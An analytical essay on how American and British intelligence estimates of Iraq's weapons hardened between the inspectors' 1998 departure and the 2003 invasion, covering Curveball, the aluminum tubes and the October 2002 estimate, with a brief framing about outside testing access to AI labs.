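# Inferring hidden weapons programs after inspectors leave: Iraq from 1998 to 2002, and what it suggests about testing access to AI labs

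## What did inspectors in Iraq provide, and what was lost when they left?

From 1991 to 1998, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for long-range missiles, and destroyed much of what they found. They left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. During those four years, American and British intelligence agencies had much less direct knowledge of Iraq's weapons but became more confident in their estimates. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, giving the weapons as their main public reason, and found no stockpiles.

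The agencies had lost their best source, their remaining sources provided little, and they had to decide what the lack of information meant. Something similar could happen with artificial intelligence, because outside bodies test companies' most advanced models largely with the companies' permission, which a company could withdraw.

### How inspection worked

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's invading army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile that could fly farther than 150 kilometers, along with the related stocks, parts, laboratories and factories, and to let international inspectors oversee their destruction or removal. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International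 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear program.

These were large programs. Iraq declared making about 3,850 tons of chemical warfare agents between 1981 and 1991, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq's chemical weapons programme*. American agencies were shocked to learn after the war that the nuclear program went well beyond anything an intelligence service had assessed. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the intelligence failure over Iraq, traces much of the agencies' later suspicion to that surprise.

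UNSCOM described its methods in a January 1999 report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The Security Council had required Iraq to disclose everything, inspectors to verify the disclosures, and the two sides then to destroy or remove the banned items under supervision. To verify the disclosures, which was the hard part, UNSCOM analyzed Iraq's declarations, visited sites, interviewed people who had worked in the programs, asked for production and destruction records, and used information from other governments. The information from other governments mattered a good deal. Robert Kelley, who inspected for the IAEA in 1992–93 and again before the invasion, recalls that in the 1990s the American, British, French and German governments freely supplied excellent intelligence on where to look (Kelley, in *Twenty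 years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*).

Besides searching for old weapons, inspectors monitored Iraq to catch it if it restarted its weapons programs. They installed cameras at sites that could serve such a program and came back to check them. The aim was an unbroken record of a site or a material, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. An inspector who has watched a factory for three years can re-check it in an afternoon, but after a three-year gap someone has to work out what happened in between. According to the PBS chronology of the inspections, the president of the Security Council protested in June 1993 at Iraq's refusal to allow cameras at two missile engine test stands. UNSCOM also monitored Iraq from the air, using American U-2 aircraft. *Aerial Surveillance Means* dates the start of these high-altitude flights to a letter of August 1, 1991, in which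 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, told Iraq that the commission would insist on flying even if Iraq refused.

Inspections produced better knowledge of Iraq's weapons programs than anything else available, though inspectors had made serious mistakes. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, the general who had run the programs, fled the country, and Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents. UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had misled it for four years, both about the size of the programs and about banned work that had continued while UNSCOM was monitoring. It had to withdraw favorable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, and admitted that they had rested mostly on Iraq's word. From then on it asked for documents or physical evidence.

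### What "unaccounted for" means

For each type of munition, UNSCOM started with what Iraq said it had made or imported, subtracted what Iraq said it had fired, lost or converted to other uses, and then subtracted what inspectors could confirm as destroyed. It called the result a material balance, and anything left over was "unaccounted for." This meant that Iraq had once had the items, or had said so, but could not show what had become of them, so they might or might not still exist.

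Gaps in the accounting were bound to appear, because in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons without the required international supervision. Iraq said, for instance, that it had blown up more than 1,000 of the 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs it had produced, but the wreckage of about 500 of them was in too poor a state for inspectors to count. The starting figures could also be wrong. In July 1998 an inspection team found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. Its figures suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so up to 6,000 more might have been left in 1991, although inspectors had not found any additional bombs. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not give it back. UNSCOM wrote that the finding invalidated the starting point of its accounting.

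For biological weapons UNSCOM did not attempt a balance at all, having no firm figure for either side of it.

The best-known unresolved item was a set of 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a chemical agent that blisters the skin and lungs. Iraq said it had "lost" them shortly after the 1991 war. According to figures from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM counted them among 41,998 munitions that Iraq had declared destroyed during the war. Inspectors accepted that about 34,000 of these had been destroyed, on evidence that included physical remains and documents, but bombing had damaged the storage sites too badly for an exact count. The 550 shells remained unaccounted for, and a table in the Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists them as part of an overall shortfall of 5,629 munitions against a total of 122,312.

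Iraq's second argument was that the missing shells no longer mattered because the mustard in them would have degraded long ago. Inspectors could test this argument. In 1997 and 1998 they recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and sampling in April 1998 found that the mustard was still 94 to 97 percent pure after seven years. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had to account for the missing shells, "which would be ready for combat use."

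The dozen shells showed that old mustard agent could still be potent, which refuted Iraq's claim that the question was moot. But they provided almost no evidence about whether the other 550 existed. Bombs might have scattered them in 1991, soldiers might have buried or abandoned them during the defeat, a clerk might have miscounted, or the regime might have kept them. Iraq's accounts would have shown the same discrepancy in each case.

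UNSCOM was still right to keep the item open. The Security Council's rules put the burden of proof on Iraq, which was reasonable because Iraq controlled the records and the sites. When Iraq demanded in August 1998 that UNSCOM either show that banned items remained or declare it disarmed, UNSCOM replied that reversing the burden would carry a high risk of serious error. Under the Council's rules, an open item meant that Iraq had not complied, but it was much weaker evidence that Iraq had weapons.

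### From the crises of 1998 to the search of 2003

The August demand was part of a year of confrontations. Iraqi officials repeatedly pledged to cooperate but kept obstructing inspections, until the UN withdrew its inspectors in mid-December 1998. American and British forces then bombed and fired missiles at Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Smaller clashes followed for years because Iraqi air defenses kept trying to hit the allied aircraft patrolling the north and south of the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Challenges and U.S. Responses*.

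By the time inspectors left Iraq, they had eliminated most of the banned weapons programs they were sent to find, but they could not rule out that something remained hidden. The IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable nuclear material it knew of. In February 1999 it reported no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts or could physically produce more, though the Arms Control Association notes that the agency said it could not be absolutely certain nothing was hidden. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the IAEA also still lacked some technical documents and any paper trail showing when and how Iraq had given up its nuclear program. A UN panel judged in 1999 that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of the banned programs. UNSCOM agreed that it had achieved a great deal but insisted that Iraq's claim to have no weapons was still impossible to verify. Kelley, who worked on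 the nuclear side, where inspectors' knowledge was most complete, remembers more certainty, with general agreement by 1998 that the programs were dead and only a few questions remained.

Early in 1999 allegations surfaced that the United States had used UNSCOM for spying, and in February its chairman, Richard Butler, said he would not seek another term, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. According to *Finding the Truth*, an article by UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, Duelfer, the Security Council was in disarray after the bombing and took a year of debate to agree on a replacement for UNSCOM. In December 1999 it created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq would not let the new body in either.

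After intense American campaigning, the Council ordered Iraq to readmit inspectors in November 2002. Inspections resumed on November 27, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). On December 7 Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, in which UNMOVIC's experts found little significant new information about banned weapons, according to the report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Over the next months inspectors found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programs, though they still could not account for some old weapons. The invasion began on March 19, 2003.

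In May 2003 the US government set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group had about 1,600 people, counting support staff, and could visit any site, read captured files and question the men who had run the programs, including Saddam Hussein. Before the war, American military and intelligence agencies had listed more than 500 possible sites. The group worked until September 2004, with Duelfer in charge for the last months. It found no stockpiles, but did find some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared.

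The WMD Commission's summary of the results lists no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. It also lists no biological stockpiles or mobile biological factories, and no substantial chemical stockpiles or credible sign of renewed chemical production. Iraq did have missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and the prewar estimates had been right about these. The government had behaved as though it were protecting stockpiles it did not have. Why it did so is a separate puzzle that involves Saddam's fears of his enemies and the habits of his officials.

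### What the agencies lost

Two kinds of document record what the American and British governments believed in the years between. The American one is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains how officials produce an NIE. A senior officer of the National Intelligence Council manages the draft, experts from the agencies argue over it, and an agency that cannot persuade the others may put its dissent in a footnote. The heads of the agencies then approve the text, but they cannot outvote the Director of Central Intelligence, to whom the estimate formally belongs. Officers told the committee that they would ideally have about three months to produce an estimate.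 In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which oversees the production of national and strategic intelligence, issued agreed assessments to ministers.

Both kinds of document depend on incoming information, and much less of it arrived after 1998. The Senate committee, whose staff interviewed more than 200 people, found that most of what American agencies knew about Iraqi weapons after the 1991 war had come from UNSCOM or from working with it. One collection manager told the staff that it was "very difficult to overstate" how far the agencies had relied on the inspectors' output. While inspectors were in the country, most of the American equipment and people assigned to Iraq served military operations, warned of attacks or supported UNSCOM, and the agencies made no concerted effort to learn about the weapons independently. Duelfer, who saw this from the inspectors' side, said that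 analysts used UNSCOM's data because it was more detailed than anything else they received, and that they did not build channels for information that would outlast UNSCOM.

The inspectors' departure exposed how little intelligence the United States was already collecting on its own about Iraq's weapons programs. The U-2 flights for UNSCOM, the site visits and the interviews all stopped. After 1998, the CIA had no human sources reporting on weapons programs from inside Iraq. An officer who took up his post in 2001 told the committee that the agency then had four Iraqi sources, all reporting on other subjects. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, where its spies would normally have been based. Analysts relied on satellite images of suspect buildings, fragmentary information about Iraqi purchases of dual-use goods (goods with both weapons uses and legitimate ones), and accounts from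 people who had already left the country. Many of these accounts came through foreign intelligence services, so US agencies could not easily judge whether a source was honest.

In October 2002, President Bush showed satellite images of Al Furat, a site where Iraq had once worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and implied that rebuilding there meant a revived nuclear program. According to Kelley, UN inspectors had known for years that Iraq had turned the site into a repair shop for anti-aircraft missiles. The images could show that someone was using and altering the building, but someone had to go inside to learn its purpose.

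The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the agencies could have done better. It said they should have used the years from 1991 to 1998 to recruit people who could keep reporting after the inspectors left, and that even afterward recruiting was not a top priority. When asked why the CIA had not put an officer into Iraq, one official said that such work was very hard to sustain and took a rare kind of officer. The committee answered that if such officers really were rare at the CIA, the fault lay in a risk-averse culture, which more money would not fix. In the agencies' defense, a review that the CIA published describes more than ten years of turmoil after the Cold War, which weakened all collection and analysis, including on Iraq. Iraq was also a police state where a recruited scientist risked his life. But the agencies could have foreseen that the inspections might end, because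 Iraq had been threatening to end them for years.

At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2000), when Iraq had been without inspectors for well over a year, a senator said there was "no idea" what Saddam was doing and added, "We can be pretty sure it is not good for us."

### More collection, or more activity?

The agencies did try to rebuild. In 2000 they set up a small center to work on their hardest collection problems, starting with Iraq's weapons. Its first report, finished that June, found that collection from human sources was negligible and relied heavily on foreign services. The agencies were making almost no use of sensors that pick up physical traces, such as chemicals in the air, and satellites were also in demand for military operations. The study recommended new approaches in every branch, including buying more commercial satellite images, and the agencies began to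 carry them out at once.

Some of the early efforts produced nothing usable. In September 2001 the CIA set up a task force on Iraqi weapons, in a division where at times fewer than half a dozen people had been working on Iraq. The task force recruited new sources, whose information led to more than 400 intelligence reports, compared with 90 in 2000, though the committee doesn't say what period the 400 covers. The CIA stepped up its efforts again from late summer 2002, but the sources it added in those last months provided no information on the biological, chemical or nuclear programs. The deputy chief of the division told the committee that "we were never able to gain direct access to Iraq's WMD programs." The sensors produced more than 800 nuclear-related reports between June 2000 and January 2003, more than 200 chemical and more than 60 biological, including both negative and positive results.

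Reports of suspicious activity can increase because surveillance has increased, even if the activity has not. Suppose a tanker truck stands at a depot on one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the depot once a month will catch the truck about once a year. If the satellite starts photographing the depot every week, it will catch the truck about five times a year, and an analyst who reads only the reported sightings may think that activity there has grown. Dividing the sightings by the number of photographs corrects for this, since the result is about one in ten in both years. But the analyst has to know how many photographs were taken, including those that never led to a report. Analysts did treat tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites in Iraq as a possible sign that weapons were being moved, although Kerr (2004) points out in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that such trucks could also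 be there for fire control.

This correction is even harder to make for human sources, because nobody can say how many "looks" a new informant represents. He may describe events from years earlier or repeat what another informant has already told another service. His reports also depend on what his handlers ask. American collectors had standing instructions to ask about the extent of Iraq's weapons activity, and none of those the committee's staff reviewed called for asking whether Iraq had the weapons at all.

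The committee's staff raised the problem with both collectors and analysts. The collectors' representatives said that collection had risen significantly in every branch and that analysts knew it. An analyst who had worked on the June 2000 study said that weapons analysts regularly attended the collection managers' meetings. The analyst said that constant feedback let them "get a gauge of whether this was a collection bias" or a real increase in activity, and that the reports often showed the activity had been going on for some time.

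Other analysts remembered it differently. A CIA specialist in biological weapons said that "we increased our collection efforts, but that did not necessarily equate to increased collection." Two analysts in the CIA's Near East office noticed no increase as a result of the study.

These accounts can both be honest. An analyst who sat in the meetings would have known about the new collection effort, while a colleague might have seen only the reports. The biological specialist was also right in a sense, because the extra reports contained so little about the weapons themselves. But the analysts who didn't know about the effort are the greater concern for the inference, because people who believe they are looking no harder than before have no reason to discount a rise in what they see. Several analysts told the committee that reporting obtained after late 2000, when the new collection had begun,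 played a significant part in their judgment that Iraq had stepped up its weapons work. Satellite reports from 2002 were key to the belief that Iraq was making chemical weapons, and analysts cited a rise in Iraqi purchasing after 2000 as evidence for all the suspected programs. Some of that rise may have been real, but nobody could say how much without a record of how much harder the agencies were looking.

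## How did American estimates change between 1998 and October 2002?

In February 1999, two months after the inspectors left, American intelligence agencies thought that Iraq still held stocks of chemical and biological agents but that its production of both was largely dormant. They saw no sign that it had restarted its nuclear program. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and active programs to make more. Most of them also judged that it had been rebuilding its nuclear program since about the time the inspectors left.

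American estimates of Iraq's biological, nuclear and chemical weapons programs changed at different times and for different reasons. The biological estimate rose first, in 1999 and 2000. The CIA began to change its nuclear estimate in 2001, but the agencies' joint judgment changed only in 2002. The chemical estimate barely changed until the spring of 2002, then rose sharply. The table gives the joint judgments as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reproduced them.

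| Date | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No reconstitution apparent | Stockpile of unknown size; production "largely dormant" | Production largely dormant (February); program "being revitalized" (August) |
| December 2000 | No reconstitution apparent | 100 tons or less; no sign of large-scale production since 1991 | One source "suggests" large-scale production; "cannot confirm" |
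| December 2001 | "Possible preparation" for renewed uranium enrichment | Up to 100 tons; "rebuilding" the ability to produce | Even chance that the program includes smallpox, on information rated "poor" |
| October 2002 | Reconstitution under way since about December 1998 (most agencies) | "Has" weapons; 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year" | "Has" weapons; most of the program "larger and more advanced" than before 1991 |

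Part of the rise in American estimates came before 2002, as shown by the classified estimates that the Senate committee described in July 2004. Some early critics had placed the whole change in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, published in January 2004, argued that the official picture became sharply more alarming from the middle of that year, without new concrete evidence to support it. It relied on what was public at the time, such as a 1999 report to Congress in which the agencies wrote that they had no "direct evidence" of rebuilding since Operation Desert Fox, though they thought it likely.

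### What the agencies believed in 1999

American analysts believed Iraq had a hidden chemical stockpile before the inspectors left. CIA analysts wrote in August 1996 that Iraq was concealing a small one. In October 1997, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, put the remaining agents and their chemical ingredients at 10 to 100 tons. Analysts based such figures on material that Iraq could not account for, so they were already treating unaccounted-for material as probably hidden while UNSCOM was still inspecting. The December 2000 estimate of 100 tons or less was essentially the same, though the agencies added a caution that mustard was the only agent likely to have survived for long after the 1991 war.

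The biological estimate is the clearest case of the agencies raising an estimate because the inspectors had left. In July 1999 the agencies wrote that without inspectors and the U-2 flights it was hard to tell whether activity at dual-use sites was related to weapons. They thought Iraq might already have resumed some production, but they had no reliable intelligence that it had, and they predicted that it would expand its biological work in the inspectors' absence. A month later, in an NIE on biological weapons worldwide, they judged that the program "is being revitalized" now that monitoring had stopped, but the committee cites no new evidence for the change.

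The nuclear analysts were more careful, though they had lost the same inspectors. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies' joint nuclear committee wrote in 1999 that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret research, but that there was still no specific evidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The agencies kept that judgment through the end of 2000. So losing the inspectors did not automatically lead analysts to inflate their estimates, at least for the first two years.

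### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Early in 2000, the biological weapons analysts got what looked like evidence from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected and was talking to a foreign intelligence service. He claimed to have worked on a project to build seven mobile factories for biological agents on trucks and rail cars, and said one had begun production in 1997. The foreign service passed his account to the DIA's human intelligence branch, which gave him the codename Curveball and circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

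The hundred reports all came from one man, Curveball, so they did not corroborate each other, and the Americans knew very little about him. The foreign service would not let them question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into a third language, and American officers translated that into English. The only American intelligence official to meet him before the war, a Defense Department specialist working with the CIA, saw him once, in May 2000, and thought that he had a terrible hangover and might be an alcoholic.

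In December 2000 the agencies acknowledged that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents, although "credible reporting from a single source" suggested large-scale production. But in an update to the worldwide estimate that same month, they wrote that new information suggested Iraq had established a "large-scale, redundant, and concealed" production capability. By October 2001, analysts at the CIA's weapons center judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told two Senate committees that "we know" Iraq could make agents in mobile units. The NIE then stated that Baghdad "has" such facilities and attributed this to multiple sources.

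The extra sources were weak. Satellite analysts had found the places Curveball described, with buildings that could have housed mobile factories, but they never saw a factory at any of the sites. A CIA analyst said that finding the sites looked like corroboration, but Curveball could have described real buildings accurately and invented what was inside.

Three other people had each supplied a single report. One was an asylum seeker, who recanted after the war. Another described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought the third to the DIA. He described mobile research laboratories but did not mention production. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that his information was unreliable and partly fabricated. But it did not withdraw his report, and by July analysts were using it again, and it went into the NIE.

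The story convinced people partly because they half expected it. Inspectors' evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that Iraq had at least considered mobile fermentation. A biological analyst at INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the committee that his colleagues already thought biological weapons programs everywhere were moving toward small, mobile plants. He called this belief "kind of like a built-in bias." Without Curveball, he said, one could honestly claim only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy parts that would support one.

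The specialist who had met Curveball raised his doubts with the analysts several times. In an email in February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council, he wrote that the foreign service was having serious trouble with Curveball and was trying to establish whether he was who he claimed to be. Nobody told Powell about these doubts. The CIA withdrew the reporting as fabricated in May 2004.

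The October 2002 estimate went further than the agencies' earlier conclusions from this material. In January 2002, DIA analysts wrote that "some aspects" of the biological program were active and that most elements were "probably" larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. In October, the agencies together judged that "all key aspects" were active and that most elements "are" larger and more advanced.

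### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear estimate changed because the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy, each 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. UN rules barred Iraq from importing such tubes because they could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

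On April 10, 2001, CIA analysts wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." The next day analysts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, disagreed. They wrote that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraqi buyers were collecting quotes from many suppliers and haggling over the price, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. They thought the tubes were more likely for rockets but could not yet name an Iraqi rocket that matched them.

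Within a month, the Energy Department's analysts had found a non-nuclear use that fit the tubes. Iraq had long made an 81-millimeter artillery rocket and had told the IAEA that it used tubes of this kind for the rocket's body. It had 160,000 of them in 1989 and 66,737 in 1996. In an eight-page paper that August, the analysts showed that the tubes in the new order had the same alloy, diameters and length. They wrote that the new tubes could be made into centrifuge rotors, but that the walls were more than three times too thick. Iraq would also have to redo its centrifuge development almost from the beginning, they wrote, with a material that performed about half as well as those it had pursued before.

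CIA analysts were not persuaded. They argued that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design named after the engineer Gernot Zippe, and that Iraq was demanding much finer manufacturing tolerances than a rocket needed. The Senate committee later found the Zippe comparison wrong, since the tubes were more than twice as long as Zippe's and had walls more than three times as thick. The argument about tolerances was better, and even after the war the Iraq Survey Group found it odd that Iraq had insisted on such precision while accepting cruder tubes from its own factories. It still concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make the rockets more accurate, and partly because they feared their boss and wanted to look as if they were solving the problem.

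The CIA's view won even though the rocket explanation was strong by August 2001, partly because the government's experts on conventional weapons made a mistake. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center judged that the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies, in part because their walls were too thick. In fact, the walls were as thick as those of the tubes Iraq had declared for its rockets in 1996. CIA analysts understandably became more confident when the rocket experts ruled out rockets.

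Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not see them. Tenet testified that he did not know about the dispute over the tubes until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. That month the CIA gave its file on the tubes to outside contractors, who consulted no other agency and reported a day later that the tubes fit a centrifuge and did not seem to fit a rocket.

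Many analysts also confused what the tubes could be used for with what Iraq wanted them for. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuge rotors. The WMD Commission found that this agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was starting to reconstitute its nuclear program, although the Energy Department disputed that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

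By the time of the NIE, both the Energy Department and INR thought the tubes were for rockets. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program, because of other signs such as purchases of magnets and meetings between Saddam Hussein and nuclear scientists. This other evidence was weak. The magnets were probably for missiles, and the gathering of scientists at suspect sites had taken place before 1998. The NIE cited a televised speech as evidence that Saddam had given Iraq's atomic energy commission new duties, but in that speech he was praising engineers for their work on medicines.

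INR alone rejected the conclusion. Its dissent appears in the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the part of the estimate that the government later declassified. INR believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means to build them, but the activities it could see did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full program. It therefore refused to guess when such a program had begun or to predict when Iraq would finish something "it does not now see happening."

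This was the best reasoning in the document, but even INR's "limited effort" overstated what Iraq was doing. The Iraq Survey Group later found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program. INR also joined the other agencies in wrongly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

For years the agencies had believed that Saddam was waiting for UN sanctions to end before he restarted the program. The majority now judged that he had probably stopped waiting and had begun reconstitution once inspectors left. They had no direct reporting of such a decision. Analysts told the committee that they inferred it from his desire for a bomb and the likelihood that he no longer expected sanctions to be lifted soon.

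The new date was hard to reconcile with the rest of the estimate. The agencies still thought Iraq would need five to seven years from the start of reconstitution to make enough material for a bomb. Counting from the end of 1998 gives 2003 to 2005, but they expected a weapon between 2007 and 2009. The officer in charge of the NIE explained that Iraq had begun "efforts" in 1999, but that the five to seven years ran only from 2002. The committee called the treatment of timing unclear and confusing. The new date is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' view in December 2000, when they had looked at the two years since the end of 1998 and seen no reconstitution.

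### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

The chemical estimate rose fastest and on the least evidence. In the spring of 2002, satellite analysts noticed a tanker truck beside a small, guarded ammunition store at the al Musayyib barracks, a base of Iraq's Republican Guard. They identified the truck as a decontamination vehicle of a type that had accompanied chemical weapons before the 1991 war. Cargo trucks came and went for a time, then the traffic stopped and someone leveled the ground around the store.

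Analysts concluded that Iraq had possibly been moving chemical munitions. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iraqi officials had stalled UN inspectors at the same barracks in 1997. But such trucks were also used for fire control, and leveling the ground is a common fire precaution. A DIA analyst said that nobody knew whether the vehicle was still connected to chemical weapons. Iraq was moving munitions at depots across the country that spring and summer, and the agencies judged most of that activity to be conventional. No other intelligence confirmed that the al Musayyib shipments were different.

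The analysts inferred production from movement. A CIA analyst told the committee that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made the agents to fill them. This was the weakest step, even judged by what the agencies already believed. In December 2000 they had written that Iraq probably still had militarily useful filled munitions from before 1991. If so, the trucks could have been carrying those, and even a clear photograph of chemical weapons being moved would have been consistent with that estimate.

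The NIE nevertheless stated that Iraq "has begun renewed production" of mustard and three nerve agents (sarin, cyclosarin and VX). Analysts had no information from al Musayyib about which agents were involved, so they listed ones that Iraq had made before and, in their judgment, could make again. The agencies did have seven reports of renewed production, but analysts at the time did not consider them highly reliable and told the committee that the conclusion that production had resumed rested largely on the truck movements.

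Analysts inferred a larger stockpile from the suspected production. The previous upper limit of 100 tons became the lower limit, and they set a new upper limit of 500 tons. That figure was roughly what Iraq had held at the time of the 1991 war, and it took account of Iraq's limited means of delivering the agents. Nobody had seen 500 tons of agent. The words "much of it added in the last year" came from the same inference, because if the trucks meant new production, it had to be recent.

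An INR analyst told the committee that the upper figure of 500 tons was calculated "very poorly." He had not dissented, because 100 tons was a long-standing estimate and "up to" 500 seemed plausible. The DIA went along because it thought the wording showed enough uncertainty. Both positions are defensible if nobody gives the number much weight, but a reader comparing it with the estimate made in 2000 would have thought that the stockpile might have grown fivefold.

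The committee called this kind of reasoning layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts in the first. They had started with a truck that might have been there to put out fires and ended with an estimate of hundreds of tons of chemical agent, which became less certain with each inference. A DIA study from September 2002 combined the old and new views uneasily. It said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making and stockpiling chemical weapons, but also that the unusual truck movements suggested Iraq was distributing them before an expected American attack.

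### Three weeks in September

The agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. On September 9, 2002, with Congress debating whether to authorize a war, Senator Richard Durbin asked Tenet for one, and other senators soon did the same. By the morning of September 12, Tenet had ordered the work to begin. The officer in charge sent out a draft on September 23 and met with the agencies' analysts for one day, September 25. The agency heads approved the estimate on October 1, and it was printed that day.

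To save time, the drafters assembled much of the estimate from existing papers. They took the majority's case on the tubes from a paper the CIA had just written. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. Two agencies were disputing the main nuclear evidence, but the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus" because none of them had a different view.

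Analysts complained afterward that the estimate had been rushed. An Energy Department analyst said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur," according to the committee's chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. INR's dissent calling the claim about uranium from Africa "highly dubious" ended up by accident in the section on aluminum tubes. But most of the analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste did not cause the basic errors. This seems right, since the CIA had held its view of the tubes for 17 months and Curveball's story had been circulating for more than two years.

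Haste probably did more damage to the wording. The agencies wrote that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. The DIA had proposed deleting "primarily" but did not think the change worth a formal dissent. A CIA analyst later told the committee that "we don't think it was 'primarily.'"

The most important words the agencies dropped were "we believe." In December 2000 they wrote, "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent," but in the opening paragraph of the 2002 key judgments they wrote, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." That unqualified statement does not appear in the body of the estimate. The officer responsible for the chemical section said he meant it as a summary of the longer text. Several analysts told the committee that in hindsight they would have preferred it to begin with "we judge" or "we assess."

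The sentence looks like a statement of fact because other judgments in the same list have their own "we judge" or "we assess." A careful reader might still carry over the "We judge" that begins the judgment just before it. Restoring the words would not have helped much, because the agencies stated with high confidence, in a separate box on confidence levels, that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons. The analysts regretted the phrasing but had believed the claim.

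### The public version

That same month the CIA published a public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) notes that it came out a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The paper compares the public and classified versions and finds that the CIA removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The public version stated as fact the classified judgment that Iraq had renewed chemical production. It also replaced "at least 100" and "possibly as much as 500" tons with "a few hundred."

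Some of the changes made Iraq look less dangerous. The CIA left out the classified estimate's claims that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that most agencies thought Iraq had started rebuilding its nuclear program in December 1998. But it added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, and omitted the estimate's judgment that Saddam would probably try this only if he feared for his regime or wanted revenge.

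The public version also removed the names of the agencies that disagreed. Readers learned that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, but not that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. Officials of the National Intelligence Council told the Senate committee that they never reveal such disagreements in public papers, because Iraq might learn which cover story the Americans would believe. This is not very convincing, since the public version mentioned the conventional explanation anyway and Iraq had declared its rockets to inspectors years before. It also doesn't explain why the CIA cut the sentence in which the agencies admitted, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

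## How did British assessments change over the same years?

In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) made a similar admission to ministers, writing that its intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy." Six months later its leading judgment was that Iraq "has a chemical and biological weapons capability." Prime Minister Tony Blair told the public that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons.

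The assessments of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) became firmer in two main steps, in May 2001 and September 2002, though the chemical assessment softened slightly in between. Two official inquiries reconstructed these changes. Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, led a review of British intelligence that reported in July 2004. Sir John Chilcot, who had served on Butler's team, led the Iraq Inquiry (2016), which had a wider remit and went through the JIC's assessments one by one.

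| Date | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Little evidence" of weapons research | "No firm evidence" of a program; some agent may be hidden | "May already be producing" agent |
| May 2001 | Research on enriching uranium judged likely but not confirmed | "Continuing" program, with "possible" production | Picture "unclear"; could produce agent within weeks |
| March 2002 | "Is pursuing" a weapons program, on "very little intelligence" | "May retain some stocks" | Has agents available; could make more within days |
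| September 2002 | No nuclear weapons | "Has" a weapons capability; recent reports of production | "Has" a weapons capability; recent reports of production |

### Worst cases without labels

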